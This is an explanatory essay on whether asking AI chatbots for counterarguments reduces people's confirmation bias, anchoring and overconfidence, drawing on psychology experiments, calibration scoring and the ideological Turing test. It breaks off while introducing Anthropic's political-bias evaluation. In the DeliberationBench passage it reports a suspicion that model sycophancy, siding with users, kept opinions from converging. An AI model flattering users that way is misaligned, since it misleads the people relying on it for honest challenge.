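# Whether asking AI for counterarguments debiases the people who ask

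## What counts as debiasing and how it is measured

People who worry about their own bias are often advised to ask a chatbot to argue against them. A chatbot is a large language model, an AI model that writes text in reply to requests, used as a conversation partner. The advice has a longer history in psychology, where the best-known experiments date from 1984, but people in those studies had to think up the objections themselves, whereas a model now writes them in seconds. Whether anyone becomes less biased depends on how the request is worded, what the model writes, how the person reads it, and how it then affects their opinion or decision.

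Suppose a woman has nearly decided to leave a steady job for one at a small company. She thinks there is an 80% chance that she will be glad of the move a year from now. Before signing, she gives a chatbot her reasons and asks for the case against. It raises the company's funding, her pension and the difficulty of returning to her old field. She reads the reply, thinks about it, and lowers her estimate to 60%.

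The drop alone does not show whether this debiased her. Her judgement may have become more accurate, meaning closer to what will happen; perhaps she had overlooked that the company's money runs out in March. Her calibration may have improved. Calibration is the match between how confident people are and how often they are right, so it can only be assessed over many judgements, and 60% is an improvement only if hopes of this kind come true for her closer to 60% of the time than 80%. Her opinion may simply have weakened, since five paragraphs of objections would make most people less sure of most things. Or the text may have moved her to the opposite view, so that she turns the job down. A questionnaire the same evening can detect a weaker opinion or a change of side. Measuring accuracy and calibration requires waiting for the outcome or using questions with known answers, which tempts researchers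 to measure opinion change instead and call it debiasing.

### Bias needs a standard

*A User's Guide to Debiasing* (Soll, Milkman and Payne, 2015) treats a bias as a deviation from an objective standard, either coherence or correspondence with reality. Judgements can be incoherent whatever the facts are, for example by violating the rules of probability. They fail to correspond with reality when people systematically misjudge the world. Debiasing means reducing either kind of systematic error. On this account, someone who plans to eat well but keeps giving in to snacks is a candidate for debiasing, while someone who plans to eat badly and does so is not, however much others would like to change his mind. Similarly, an opinion is not an error just because a model can write a good case against it.

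Soll and colleagues also don't count supplying new facts as debiasing. A person who learns of a new option may decide better, but she may already have been doing her best with what she knew. They do count repackaging information so that people use it properly, such as graphing a retiree's income under different pension starting dates. A chatbot's counterargument usually mixes the two. The woman with the job offer may learn something new about the company's finances and also be reminded of her pension, which she already knew about. The distinction matters for the advice to ask for counterarguments, because if the new facts were what helped her, she could presumably have got them by asking the chatbot an ordinary question.

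### Which parts of confirmation bias a counterargument could reach

Debiasing usually targets confirmation bias, which is seeking, interpreting or weighing evidence in a way that favours what one already believes. In *Confirmation Bias*, a review of the experiments, Nickerson (1998) stresses that people mostly do this unwittingly. An attorney who gathers only helpful evidence is doing her job, whereas someone with confirmation bias is selective in the same way but believes she is weighing the matter fairly.

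Some confirmation bias occurs when people search for evidence. In Peter Wason's 1960 task, participants saw the numbers 2-4-6 and had to discover the rule behind them by proposing other triplets. Many guessed "successive even numbers", tried only triplets that fitted the guess, and were told "yes" each time. If the rule was merely that the numbers increase, such triplets could never reveal the mistake. A counterargument ought to help most directly with search, because it shows people something they would not have looked for. Researchers can also observe search as it happens. In *Characterizing the Influence of Confirmation Bias on Web Search Behavior*, a study of 275 people, the group with a positive confirmation bias spent an average of 270 seconds on a search, compared with 437 seconds in the neutral group, although both groups opened about five pages.

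Biased interpretation is harder to correct with counterarguments. Nickerson describes an experiment by Darley and Gross (1983) in which two groups watched the same videotape of a child taking a test. Those who believed she came from a well-off home rated her above her grade level, and those who believed she came from a poor one rated her below it. Watching more of the tape would probably not have resolved the disagreement. A counterargument is also evidence, so a biased reader can explain it away too.

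An objection has a better chance of debiasing someone if it challenges how they interpret the evidence. In Bayesian terms, the weight of an observation D for a hypothesis H is the likelihood ratio, P(D | H) / P(D | not H), and people often consider only the numerator. Suppose a woman with a job offer remembers a warm interview, which a good employer would give her with probability 0.9. If a company desperate for staff would do so with probability 0.8, the ratio is 1.125 and the interview is very weak evidence that the employer is good. An objection that supplies the second probability, which she had overlooked, corrects an error of interpretation.

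Overconfidence tends to follow from one-sided search and reading. Nickerson cites a mock-jury study in which people who built a single account of events were more confident in their decisions than those who tried to weigh both sides. Almost any objection will lower confidence, which makes overconfidence look like the easiest part to treat, but the same objection also lowers confidence that was justified.

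Confirmation bias is difficult to test for directly. *The Measurement of Individual Differences in Cognitive Biases* found no earlier study that reported a reliable objective measure of it, and instead adapted an older task. In this task, people choose interview questions to check whether a candidate is, for example, an extrovert. The biased choice is a question that presupposes the answer.

### The same softening can help or harm

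The usual measure for judgements that turn out true or false is the Brier score, which Brier (1950) set out for weather forecasting in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*. It is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better: perfect forecasts score 0, and saying 50% every time scores 0.25.

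Lichtenstein, Fischhoff and Phillips (1976), in *Calibration of Probabilities*, give the standard illustration of calibration. Of all the statements to which a person assigns a probability of 80%, 80% should prove true. If only 70% do, she is overconfident; if 95% do, she is underconfident. The link to the Brier score is short. Someone who says *p* and is right a fraction *q* of the time scores, on average,

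*q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*² = (*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*).

The term (*p* − *q*)² is the penalty for bad calibration, and it is zero when stated confidence equals the hit rate. Suppose a counterargument lowers people's confidence from 80% to 60% without changing their answers.

| How often the person is right | Average score at 80% | Average score at 60% |
|---|---|---|
| 80% of the time | 0.16 | 0.20 |
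| 70% of the time | 0.22 | 0.22 |
| 55% of the time | 0.31 | 0.25 |

The well-calibrated person's score gets worse and the overconfident person's improves, with the break-even point at a hit rate of 70%. An experimenter who recorded only confidence would see the same change in all three people. Even the gain in the bottom row is modest, because that person has stopped overclaiming but has not learned which of her answers are wrong. Her 0.25 is what she would have scored by saying 50% to everything.

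Lichtenstein and colleagues describe a way of splitting the score into calibration, knowledge and resolution. Knowledge depends on how often the person picks the right answer, and resolution is her ability to sort her surer judgements from her shakier ones. If a person says 80% to everything but is right 80% of the time on half her judgements and 55% of the time on the other half, her average score is 0.235, where lower is better. If a model objects to everything with equal force and she drops to 60% throughout, her average improves slightly to 0.225, but her score on the more reliable half gets worse. If the objections move her to 60% only on the shakier half, she scores 0.205. Most of that extra gain is resolution, and it requires objections that are more convincing when she is wrong than when she is right.

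Research on false news faces the same difficulty. *Who Falls for Misinformation and Why?* separates the ability to tell true claims from false ones, the general readiness to accept claims, and a preference for claims that suit one's own side. A person who becomes more doubtful about everything has changed only her readiness to accept claims. Traits such as a habit of reflection were associated with better discernment, but not with either of the other two.

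A better Brier score also does not prove that bias fell. In a forecasting tournament that a US intelligence agency sponsored from 2011 to 2015, researchers gave randomly chosen participants training that warned them against overconfidence, confirmation bias and neglect of base rates. *Bias, Information, Noise* (Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues, 2021) later estimated how much of the training's benefit came from changes in each of the three. It defines bias as leaning consistently in one direction, here mostly towards expecting too much change in the world, and noise as scatter unrelated to the outcome. Thirty days before the answers were known, forecasters working alone scored 0.21 without the training and 0.19 with it. Less noise accounted for an improvement of 6.2% of the untrained group's expected score, and less bias for 0.8%. Better information contributed nothing.

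So training designed to reduce bias worked almost entirely by making people more consistent. But Satopää and colleagues' model counts overconfidence as noise, so the training may well have reduced some of what most psychologists would call bias. Teamwork was the only treatment that clearly reduced bias in their narrower sense, and the teams had instructions to second-guess each other.

### Questions without an answer key

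Many of the questions people bring to a chatbot, from tax policy to whether to move house, have no outcome to score answers against, but researchers can still detect some inconsistencies in people's judgments. The clearest example is anchoring, the pull of a starting number on an estimate, which occurs even when the number is random. Suppose two groups guess the value of the same used car, one after seeing an irrelevant figure of £4,000 and the other after seeing £12,000, and their average guesses are £6,500 and £9,000. The £2,500 gap shows anchoring whatever the car is worth. If counterarguments shrink the gap to £1,000, they have reduced anchoring. If they instead lower both averages by £1,000, opinions have changed but the bias has not. A smaller gap doesn't guarantee better estimates, because both groups could converge on a bad one. Gaps from different experiments also may not be comparable,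 since *The heuristics-and-biases inventory*, a catalogue of tasks for 41 heuristics and biases, lists more than one measure of anchoring.

A difference between groups is less informative when the right response is unclear. Zenker, Dahlman and colleagues (2018), in *Reasons Pro et Contra as a Debiasing Technique in Legal Contexts*, asked Swedish judges how far a witness's earlier conviction for weapons offences damaged his credibility in an assault trial. Some judges first had to write down reasons why it would and why it would not. The researchers had no correct answer for comparison, so they treated a difference between the groups as a sign of bias, and a lower weight on the conviction as a sign that the technique had worked. Seven of the 143 professional judges who did not receive the instruction thought the conviction counted clearly or strongly against the witness, compared with none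 of the 96 who wrote reasons. Among lay judges, the proportions were nearly the same (15 of 201 without the instruction and 13 of 171 with it). Zenker and colleagues call the evidence for an effect on the professionals weak. Under this design, the technique would also have counted as a success if it had led judges to give a relevant conviction too little weight.

Attitude extremity, the distance of an opinion from the midpoint of its scale, is an even worse proxy for error. The midpoint depends on the question's wording. A person who strongly agrees that a country should "dramatically accelerate" solar power might answer differently if the word were "modestly", even though her view of energy is the same. Extreme answers can also be right, in which case moving people towards the middle makes them less accurate. Satopää and colleagues point out that forecasters with good information, little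 noise and little bias will tend to give probabilities relatively close to 0 or 1.

*DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) proposes a way to tell good influence from bad without having to agree on which opinion is right. Its standard is the deliberative poll. In these polls, a random sample of citizens state their views, read balanced briefings, talk in small groups, question competing experts and then state their views again. Hewitt and colleagues argue that it counts in a model's favour if conversations with it shift average opinion in the same direction as such polls did. They had 4,088 Americans discuss 65 proposals, on subjects from taxes to chatbots, with GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4, Grok 4, Llama 4 Scout or DeepSeek V3.1, except that a quarter of the participants talked about travel instead.

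The average shifts in opinion after the chats correlated with those in the polls, while the travel group's shifts did not. But the gap between Democrats and Republicans, which had narrowed by 0.31 points in the polls, did not narrow after the chats. The overall spread of opinion grew by about 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 10, though the difference from the travel group was not statistically significant. Hewitt and colleagues suspect that sycophancy, a model's tendency to side with its user, kept opinions from converging, but they did not confirm it.

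*DeliberationBench* seems promising as a check on models' influence across a whole population, but less useful for judging whether one person has been debiased. Averages can correlate even if many individuals move the wrong way, and Hewitt and colleagues concede that a model might depart from a poll for good reasons. The experiment also did not test counterarguments specifically. The instructions in the supplement invited people to explore their own views with a discussion partner, but did not tell them to ask for opposing arguments.

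### What a fair test compares

The travel condition shows why the choice of comparison matters. It rules out the effect of merely talking to a chatbot. Hewitt and colleagues take it to rule out the effect of people thinking about the issue on their own, but people chatting about travel are not thinking about tax, so it doesn't show what ten minutes of solitary thought about tax would have done.

A fair test of the advice needs a group without AI whose members answer, spend as long on the same question as the AI users do, and answer again, because a second look can improve an answer by itself. Soll and colleagues report that averaging two estimates from one person typically improves accuracy about half as much as averaging the estimates of two people.

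Another group should get an ordinary answer to the same question from the same model, with no request for counterarguments. If this group improves as much as the group that reads counterarguments, the improvement comes from the information the model provides rather than from its arguing the other side.

The remaining comparison is with people who try to write the counterarguments themselves. Nickerson reports that participants who did not volunteer reasons against their own position could produce them when explicitly asked. Where asking people for their own counterarguments is enough to debias them, the chatbot saves effort but does not improve judgement further.

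Random assignment to these groups will not help much if more people drop out of one group than another. Zenker and colleagues got back fewer questionnaires from the professional judges who had to write reasons than from those who did not, and they also excluded anyone in the writing group who gave no reasons. The people who remain in such a group may be more patient or open-minded. The questions also need to include plenty that participants get right at the start, with results for these reported separately. If everyone starts out wrong, any objection that persuades people will seem to debias them.

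## How considering the opposite works when people do it themselves

Psychologists call arguing against oneself "considering the opposite". A person can do this by thinking of reasons why her judgement might be wrong, or by asking how she would have seen the evidence had it pointed the other way. The best-known test of the technique built on a 1979 experiment in which Charles Lord, Lee Ross and Mark Lepper gave supporters and opponents of the death penalty the same two studies to read.

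### Two readings of the same evidence

Lord, Ross and Lepper surveyed 151 Stanford undergraduates and picked 48 with strong, consistent views on the death penalty, half for it and half against. The students read about two studies that the researchers had invented. One found that the death penalty deters murder, and the other found that it does not. One study followed murder rates over time and the other compared states. The researchers varied which method went with which finding, so neither side's evidence was better overall. For each study, the students saw the result first, then read about the method and the criticisms of it. They rated how well done and how convincing the study was on scales from −8 to 8.

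Each side preferred the study that agreed with it. *Does Counter-Attitudinal Information Cause Backlash?* (Guess and Coppock, 2020) repeated the procedure with 118 people online and got nearly the same pattern. The figures below are the average rating of the study that found deterrence minus the average rating of the study that did not.

| | 1979 experiment | Replication |
|---|---|---|
| Supporters, how well done | 3.1 | 3.2 |
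| Supporters, how convincing | 3.2 | 4.1 |
| Opponents, how well done | −1.8 | −2.8 |
| Opponents, how convincing | −2.2 | −2.2 |

The same pattern appears in people's views on violent video games as in their views on the death penalty. *I Am Right, You Are Wrong*, a study of 662 people, found that believers in harmful effects gave an average quality rating of 4.71 to a study that found such effects and 3.21 to one that found none, while sceptics gave 3.36 and 4.15. Part of the explanation is that people work harder on arguments they dislike. *A Disconfirmation Bias in the Evaluation of Arguments* (Edwards and Smith, 1996) found in two experiments that people spent longer on arguments that conflicted with their beliefs, looked for more ways to refute them, and so judged them weaker.

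The 1979 students also said that reading both studies had pushed them further towards the side they started on, supporters by 1.5 points and opponents by 1.7. This became the famous part of the experiment, but it has held up much less well. The online replication found even larger self-reported shifts, and *The Attitude Polarization Phenomenon* (Miller, McHoskey and colleagues, 1993) also found polarisation in the changes people reported on capital punishment. But Guess and Coppock know of no replication that measured opinions before and after and found the two sides moving apart. *Effects of Evidence on Attitudes* (Kuhn and Lao, 1996) concluded that some people, but not many, become more extreme after reading mixed evidence.

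The original experiment also had no comparison group, since every student read one study from each side. Guess and Coppock, in their full experiment, randomly varied how much evidence people read for and against deterrence. Among people who began with moderate views, each study supporting deterrence raised belief in it by about 0.25 points on a seven-point scale, and each study against it lowered belief by about 0.24. Each study against deterrence also lowered belief among people with extreme views, by 0.31 points, but the effect of supporting evidence on them was too small to distinguish from zero.

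People can thus judge unwelcome evidence harshly and still move towards it. In a test of counterarguments, a reader who calls an objection weak may still have changed her mind a little. This also narrows the problem that considering the opposite has to solve, because the double standard in judging evidence is well established, but there is little sign that opposing evidence usually pushes people away from the view it supports.

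### The experiments of 1984

Lord, Preston and Lepper (1984) proposed in *Considering the opposite a corrective strategy for social judgement* that the double standard arises because people fail to think of possibilities that conflict with their current beliefs. If so, making people think of those possibilities should help more than urging them to be fair.

Their first experiment reused the death penalty studies and compared two instructions to participants. The first was to be "as objective and unbiased as possible" and to think of themselves as a judge or juror weighing all the evidence impartially. The second was to ask themselves at each step whether they would have rated the study equally high or low if its results had come out the other way. The psychologist Tom Stafford gives the wording of both in *How to overcome bias*.

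In the version of the materials that Guess and Coppock used, one study compares ten pairs of neighbouring states and finds more murders in the death penalty state in eight of the pairs. A supporter of the death penalty might object that a different ten pairs might have given a different result. Following the instruction, she imagines that the death penalty states had fewer murders in eight of the ten pairs, and asks herself whether she would still have complained about the choice of states. If not, she has to drop the complaint or apply it to the studies she likes as well.

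The appeal to fairness had no noticeable effect. Participants who received it still thought the evidence favoured their own side, as participants had in 1979. Those who considered the opposite did not rate the study that supported their side as the better one, and their views did not become more extreme. The result on ratings is more trustworthy than the result on extremity, given what later researchers found about polarisation.

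The second experiment examined how people test their impressions of someone's personality. People tend to ask questions that presuppose the answer, such as asking a supposed extrovert how he livens up a party. Across the two experiments, Lord and colleagues prompted people to consider the opposite, both by telling them to and by giving them materials that made the opposite possibility more noticeable. In both experiments, this corrected the bias more than telling people to be fair and unbiased did.

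Stafford argues from this that people who show confirmation bias probably already want the truth but lack a method for finding it. If they were biased because they wanted their side to win, a reminder to be impartial should have weakened that motive, but the reminder failed and a method worked. The argument is reasonable but not conclusive, since a single sentence from an experimenter may be too weak to change what anyone wants. The comparison does count against the simpler explanation that participants were just doing what the researchers wanted, because the appeal to fairness made the desired behaviour far more obvious but had less effect.

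Wanting to be fair also does little to help someone who believes she already is. She needs something to do differently, and imagining the opposite result gives her a specific check that can show when she is being unfair.

In an older experiment, reported in *The Open-Mindedness of the Counterattitudinal Role Player*, Greenwald (1969) found that people judge arguments more evenly when they expect to argue the other side. People who expect to make a case have a practical reason to notice its good points, so the effects of motive and method are hard to separate here. Someone who has a chatbot make the case instead doesn't have that reason.

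The death penalty instruction also differs from the usual advice to ask a chatbot for counterarguments. Participants only had to judge both studies by the same standard, not argue against their own view, and a supporter of the death penalty could do that perfectly and remain a supporter. A list of arguments against the death penalty would have given her more to think about, but might not have exposed the double standard in how she judged the studies.

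Thinking in opposites also seems to help people search for evidence. In Wason's 2-4-6 task, someone who suspects the rule is "successive even numbers" might try the opposite of even and propose 3-5-7. A "yes" would immediately disprove her guess. *Thinking in opposites improves hypothesis testing performance in Wason’s rule-discovery task* found that participants trained to use opposites were significantly more likely to solve it. The task suits the method unusually well, because "even" has a clearer opposite than something like a job offer does, and the experimenter answers immediately.

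### Reasons against one's own answer

The version of considering the opposite that most resembles asking for counterarguments comes from research on overconfidence. In *Reasons for Confidence*, Koriat, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980) suspected that people who have picked an answer look for reasons to support it and disregard whatever contradicts it, so that their confidence reflects one-sided reasons.

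In the first experiment, people listed reasons for and against each of two possible answers to a question before choosing one. Their confidence then matched their accuracy much better. In the second, simpler experiment, people chose an answer first and then wrote one reason supporting it, one reason contradicting it, or one of each. Only writing a contradicting reason improved the match between confidence and accuracy.

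The people who wrote a supporting reason also had to stop, think about the question again and write something down, so extra effort alone cannot explain the improvement. Presumably they had already thought of supporting reasons when they chose their answer, so they learned nothing new by writing one down.

But becoming less confident in every answer would also have improved the calibration of people who started out overconfident. The contradicting reasons helped people tell wrong answers from right ones only if they lowered confidence more on the wrong ones.

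### What an anchor makes easy to remember

The most detailed account of how the technique might work comes from research on anchoring. According to the theory of selective accessibility, a person who hears a suggested price for a used car first considers whether the car could be worth that much. If the price is high, she thinks of the low mileage and the new tyres. Those facts then come to mind easily when she makes her own estimate, so the estimate is high. This can happen even if she doesn't trust the suggested price.

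Some evidence for the theory comes from reaction times. *Overlap of accessible information undermines the anchoring effect* recounts that people who had compared the average price of a car with a high figure were then faster to recognise words associated with luxury cars. The anchor had apparently made matching knowledge easier to recall. A preconception about a person or a policy could likewise make the facts that fit it the easiest to recall.

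On this theory, the remedy is to recall relevant knowledge that the anchor didn't bring to mind. Mussweiler, Strack and Pfeiffer (2000), in *Overcoming the Inevitable Anchoring Effect*, tested this with car experts, who estimated a car's value after hearing someone else's figure. Experts who first listed arguments against the figure gave estimates further from it. The exercise evidently helped even experts, who knew plenty about cars but didn't use enough of that knowledge without the prompt.

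In a second study, on the chances of election outcomes, Mussweiler and colleagues found that the effects of the anchor and of considering the opposite were additive, which means that each shifts the estimate by about the same amount whether or not the other is present. Suppose a high anchor adds £1,000 to people's estimates of a car's value and thinking about its faults takes off £600. Together they leave estimates £400 too high instead of £1,000. But a buyer who saw no anchor and had the price right would end up £600 too low after thinking about the faults.

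So the technique pushes a judgement in the other direction more than it removes a bias. It helps when the judgement is wrong and the push is in the right direction. Experimenters can arrange both because they choose the anchor. But someone who wonders whether she is too keen on a job doesn't know that she is, and she may already be too hesitant.

### Two reasons from 1,221 public employees

A later experiment, reported in *Designing to Debias* (Nagtegaal, Tummers and colleagues, 2020), measured how much a brief version of the technique can reduce an anchor's effect. The participants were 1,221 public managers and employees in the United Kingdom, recruited through an online platform. They set the maximum number of days for answering a citizen's email and rated an employee's performance from 0 to 100. Each question came with a high or a low anchor. Half the participants also had to give two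 reasons why the high anchor was too high or the low anchor too low.

| Average answer | Low anchor | Low anchor, two reasons | High anchor, two reasons | High anchor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Days to answer an email | 3.7 | 5.2 | 19.0 | 23.7 |
| Performance rating | 69.7 | 71.7 | 81.6 | 88.2 |

Writing two reasons, which took a minute or two, moved the average away from the anchor in all four comparisons. The gap between the high and low groups shrank from 20 days to 14 in the email question and from 18.6 points to 9.8 in the ratings. Most of the anchoring remained in the email question, and about half remained in the ratings.

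The benefit was also uneven when Nagtegaal and colleagues looked at managers and other employees separately. Only the employees significantly lowered their answers to the email question after a high anchor, and only the managers raised their performance ratings after a low one. The researchers had not planned this comparison and warn that it included too few people to detect small effects, so this pattern may not mean much.

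A more basic difficulty in interpreting the result is that asking someone why a figure is too high tells her that it is too high. Some participants may have adjusted their answers because of that hint, without recalling anything new. A group told that the figure was too high but not asked for reasons would have helped to settle this, but the experiment didn't include one. Nagtegaal and colleagues mention another possibility, that having to write down reasons makes people feel accountable for their answers.

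The experimenters specified the direction because earlier research had found this more effective than asking for reasons in general. This makes sense if the aim is to counter a known anchor. But it also means they had already done the part people find hardest on their own, which is recognising which way they are leaning.

A similar test, in which people rated a business supplier, was less encouraging. In *The power of past performance in multidimensional supplier evaluation and supplier selection*, people who had seen a high anchor gave the supplier an average cost score of 6.21 if they had not considered the opposite and 5.75 if they had. They put the chance of using the supplier again at 74% without the technique and 68% with it. The service score hardly changed. The differences in the cost score and the chance of reuse were statistically significant only in a one-sided test, which looks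 for an effect only in the predicted direction.

When Swedish judges wrote down reasons for and against, there was weak evidence of an effect among professional judges and almost none among lay judges. Together with the earlier results, this suggests that considering the opposite often helps somewhat. The complete elimination of bias reported in 1984 seems to be the exception.

Recall may not be the whole explanation either. *How Can Debiasing Research Aid Efforts to Reduce Discrimination?*, a review of ways to reduce bias, describes two alternatives. People who have two possibilities in front of them may split the difference, or the second possibility may make them uncertain, so they choose an answer near the middle. Either would shrink the gap in an anchoring experiment even if people recalled no useful facts.

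### A second guess at the same number

Deliberately averaging two of one's own estimates can be useful. Herzog and Hertwig (2009) asked people to make an estimate, imagine that it was wrong, think about why, and then make another, and scored the average of the two. Mandel, Collins and colleagues (2020) report in *Effect of confidence interval construction on judgment accuracy* that this average was more accurate than the average of two estimates made without the instruction. Herzog and Hertwig argued that the instruction leads people to draw on different knowledge the second time, so the errors in the two estimates partly cancel.

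Averaging two estimates can reduce the error even when the second is worse than the first. Suppose a person estimates that an event happened in 1800, when it happened in 1820. If her second estimate is 1850, the average is 1825, and her error falls from 20 years to 5. In general, if the first estimate is wrong by *e*, the average is closer to the truth whenever the second estimate's error lies between *e* and −3*e*. In this case, any second estimate between 1800 and 1880 will help. But if she decides that 1800 was too late and says 1780, the average is 1790, and her error grows to 30 years.

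*Quantifying Accuracy Improvement in Sets of Pooled Judgments* (White and Antonakis, 2013) disputed the advantage of the instruction. People who give the same number twice cannot gain from averaging, and the original scoring was sensitive to how often this happened. When White and Antonakis reanalysed the data with measures that did not depend on repeated answers, the two groups improved equally. The instruction may still be worth using, since getting people to move away from their first answer is arguably part of its purpose. But the reanalysis weakens the claim that people bring better knowledge to their second estimate when they imagine they were wrong than when they simply try again.

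Mandel and colleagues tested a less direct way to make people think about alternatives. Experts making estimates for risk assessments often have to give the lowest and highest plausible values before their best guess, on the theory that this makes them consider a wider range of evidence. In three experiments, 550 people in the United States and Canada estimated quantities such as the percentage of an adult's bones that are in the head, or the percentage of other participants who had recently petted a cat. Half gave their best guess first and half gave it last.

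| | Average error, best guess first | Average error, best guess last |
|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1a | 22.1 points | 20.5 points |
| Experiment 1b | 21.6 points | 19.7 points |
| Experiment 2 | 21.5 points | 20.1 points |

The order made no significant difference in eight of nine tests, and Mandel and colleagues advise scepticism about the method. That seems slightly harsh, because errors were smaller with the best guess last in all three experiments, and the pooled effect of 0.285 standard deviations was small but distinguishable from zero. Still, an improvement of one to two percentage points is not much for three extra questions. The order also didn't improve calibration. After the researchers adjusted everyone's ranges to a stated confidence of 80%, they contained the right answer only 62% to 67% of the time.

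These experiments did not test considering the opposite, because participants did not have to give a reason for doubting anything. A person can name a lowest and a highest value by adding a margin on either side of her first hunch. The results suggest that a procedure that leaves room for alternatives won't necessarily make people think about them.

### When the reasons are hard to find

Thinking of more reasons against a judgement doesn't always reduce bias more. In *When Debiasing Backfires*, Sanna, Schwarz and Stocker (2002) studied hindsight bias, the feeling that an outcome was bound to happen once one knows that it did. Thinking of two ways events could have turned out differently reduced the bias, but being told to think of ten did not, and it could make the known outcome seem more inevitable.

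The usual explanation is that people pay attention to how hard the thinking feels as well as to what they come up with. Suppose the woman with the job offer tries to list ten reasons to turn it down. The commute and the pension come quickly, the fourth reason takes a while, and after the sixth she is stuck. She now has more reasons against the job than she had before, but the struggle to find them makes her think there can't be much wrong with it.

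Difficulty finding objections is sometimes fair evidence. If she has looked into the company carefully and can find almost nothing against it, that counts in its favour. But it is a mistake to judge the job by whether she can list ten objections, because the number is arbitrary and most people would run out sooner on most subjects, even when the job is one they should refuse.

Psychologists have also studied this effect of ease and difficulty beyond hindsight. In the meta-analysis *Does Ease Mediate the Ease-of-Retrieval Effect?*, Weingarten and Hutchinson (2018) combined 263 studies that asked people for a few or many examples of something before they made a judgement. The average effect was medium-sized, but they estimated that correcting for the tendency to publish successful experiments could reduce it by up to a third. The feeling of ease accounted for only a third to a half of the effect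 in the standard experiments. People who have to produce many examples may also start including weak ones, which could make a case less convincing regardless of how difficult the task felt.

The general effect therefore looks real, though smaller than the published studies suggest. The evidence that it makes debiasing increase bias is much weaker, and nobody has established how many reasons people must give before the harm begins. Nagtegaal and colleagues chose to ask for two reasons after testing their questions on six academics and public employees, who found the first two easy and the third harder. The researchers suspect that the right number varies by case.

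*Effective mitigation of the belief perseverance bias after the retraction of misinformation* gave one of its groups the reasons, which spares people the struggle of thinking of them, but ready-made reasons may not work in the same way. A person who writes her own list at least learns how quickly she runs out of reasons. A chatbot will supply ten objections to a good job as readily as to a bad one, so she can't judge the job by the length of its list.

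## Whether AI models write steelmen or token opposition

The woman with the job offer has to judge how good the objections are, since she can't go by their number. The best reply would be a steelman, the strongest version of a view one does not hold, stated so that well-informed people who hold it would accept it as theirs. The worst would be token opposition, meaning objections that look like disagreement but are generic, hedged or easy to dismiss. An example is "Small companies can be risky, though many people thrive in them", which is generic because it applies to every small company, and hedged because the second half cancels the first.

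The "strongest version" of an argument is too vague to test, but the phrase covers at least five properties that researchers could check separately: whether people who hold the opposing view accept the argument as theirs, whether it answers the reasons the user gave, whether it is specific to the question, whether it is as strong as the best case people have made for that side, and whether it avoids qualifications that cancel it out.

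An argument can have some of these properties without the others. Suppose the woman wrote that she wants the job because she would learn more in a small team. The news that the company will run out of money in March is specific and strong, but it doesn't address her reason. The objection "Nobody in a team of six has time to teach you" does address it, but would apply to any team of six. Each existing test covers one or two of the properties.

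### What the other side would accept

The philosopher Daniel Dennett advised debaters to restate an opponent's position so well that the opponent thanks them for it. In 2011 the economist Bryan Caplan proposed a similar challenge, the ideological Turing test. A person passes by arguing for the other side well enough that its members believe she is one of them. The name comes from Alan Turing's test of whether a machine can pass for a human.

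In *The Ideological Turing Test*, Brand, Brady and Stafford (2025) ran a version of that test on three British controversies: veganism, Covid-19 vaccines and Brexit. They recruited 600 people, 100 from each side of each topic. Each person wrote three reasons that someone on their own side might give and three that an opponent might give. Another 1,200 people, who didn't know which side the writers were on, rated how strongly they agreed with the reasons, from 1 to 7. Ten people from each side rated each reason.

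An imitation passed if people who really held the view agreed with it at least as much as they did, on average, with reasons from their own side. The ratings below all come from people who held the view.

| Imitation | Average rating of imitations | Average rating of genuine reasons | Share of imitations that passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vegans arguing against veganism | 4.46 | 4.49 | 71% |
| Non-vegans arguing for veganism | 5.81 | 6.00 | 71% |
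| Vaccine supporters arguing against vaccines | 5.00 | 5.57 | 54% |
| Vaccine opponents arguing for vaccines | 5.21 | 5.96 | 54% |
| Leavers arguing for Remain | 4.88 | 5.12 | 64% |
| Remainers arguing for Leave | 4.97 | 5.23 | 66% |

More than half of the imitations passed on every topic. Experimental History's *Both Democrats and Republicans can pass the Ideological Turing Test* found that American partisans did well too. The human baseline is therefore fairly high, and a model should at least match it before anyone calls its arguments steelmen.

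But passing was easier than it sounds, because Brand and colleagues set the pass mark at the average rating of the genuine reasons, rounded to the nearest point on the scale. Non-vegans were lukewarm about their own side's reasons, so an argument against veganism could pass with a 4, which meant "neither agree nor disagree". Only 32% of the vegans' attempts got "agree" or "strongly agree" from non-vegans, compared with 71% of the non-vegans' attempts when vegans rated them. The researchers also deleted insults and put everything into the first person, so that "they might be scared of needles" became "I am scared of needles". The pass rates therefore don't reflect the writers' original tone, which might have revealed that some of them didn't hold the view they were arguing for.

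A more serious limitation for identifying steelmen is that people can agree with a weak argument. The writers had to give reasons that someone might offer, not necessarily good ones, and the raters reported only whether they agreed. Brand and colleagues chose this design because they think open-mindedness depends more on knowing the variety of reasons people have than on constructing the single best one. The test can catch a caricature, but a commonplace such as "I like the taste of meat" should pass easily, even though it would do little to challenge a vegan's position.

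According to Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025), the company wants Claude, its family of models, to pass the ideological Turing test when someone asks for the best case for a view. The direct test would be to show Claude's arguments to people who hold the view and see whether they agree with those arguments as much as with arguments from their own side. No one seems to have published such a test of a current model, though two studies from 2026 come close.

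In *LLM-impersonated debate contributions are more authentic, relevant and coherent than their original*, Herbold, Trautsch and colleagues (2026) had a language model impersonate guests on the BBC programme *Question Time*, where politicians and other public figures answer questions from an audience. 404 Media reports that the study covered 112 speakers and that a representative sample of 948 people in the UK rated the answers. The raters judged the impersonations more authentic, more relevant to the question and more coherent than the speakers' real answers. Differences in style did not explain the result.

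This suggests that a model can sound like someone who holds a given view. But the raters were from the general public and may not know what a speaker's supporters would accept. A politician answering live on television also rarely makes the best available case, so beating one is a low standard for a steelman.

In *A moral Turing test* (2026), participants read justifications for moral and non-moral choices, some written by people and some by language models. They identified the source correctly more often than chance but less than 75% of the time, and overall they did not agree more with one source than the other. Readers seem about as willing to accept a model's reasons as a person's. It is less clear whether they would accept a model's statement of a view they hold deeply, because people know their own views in more detail and can notice what is missing.

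### Equal effort for both sides

Anthropic measures whether a model helps one political side as thoroughly as the other. Its evaluation consists of 1,350 pairs of requests on 150 topics, mostly from US politics. Each pair approaches the same topic from opposing perspectives, such as Democratic and Republican views on healthcare. Some requests ask for a persuasive essay, others for an evaluation of evidence, a story or a joke.

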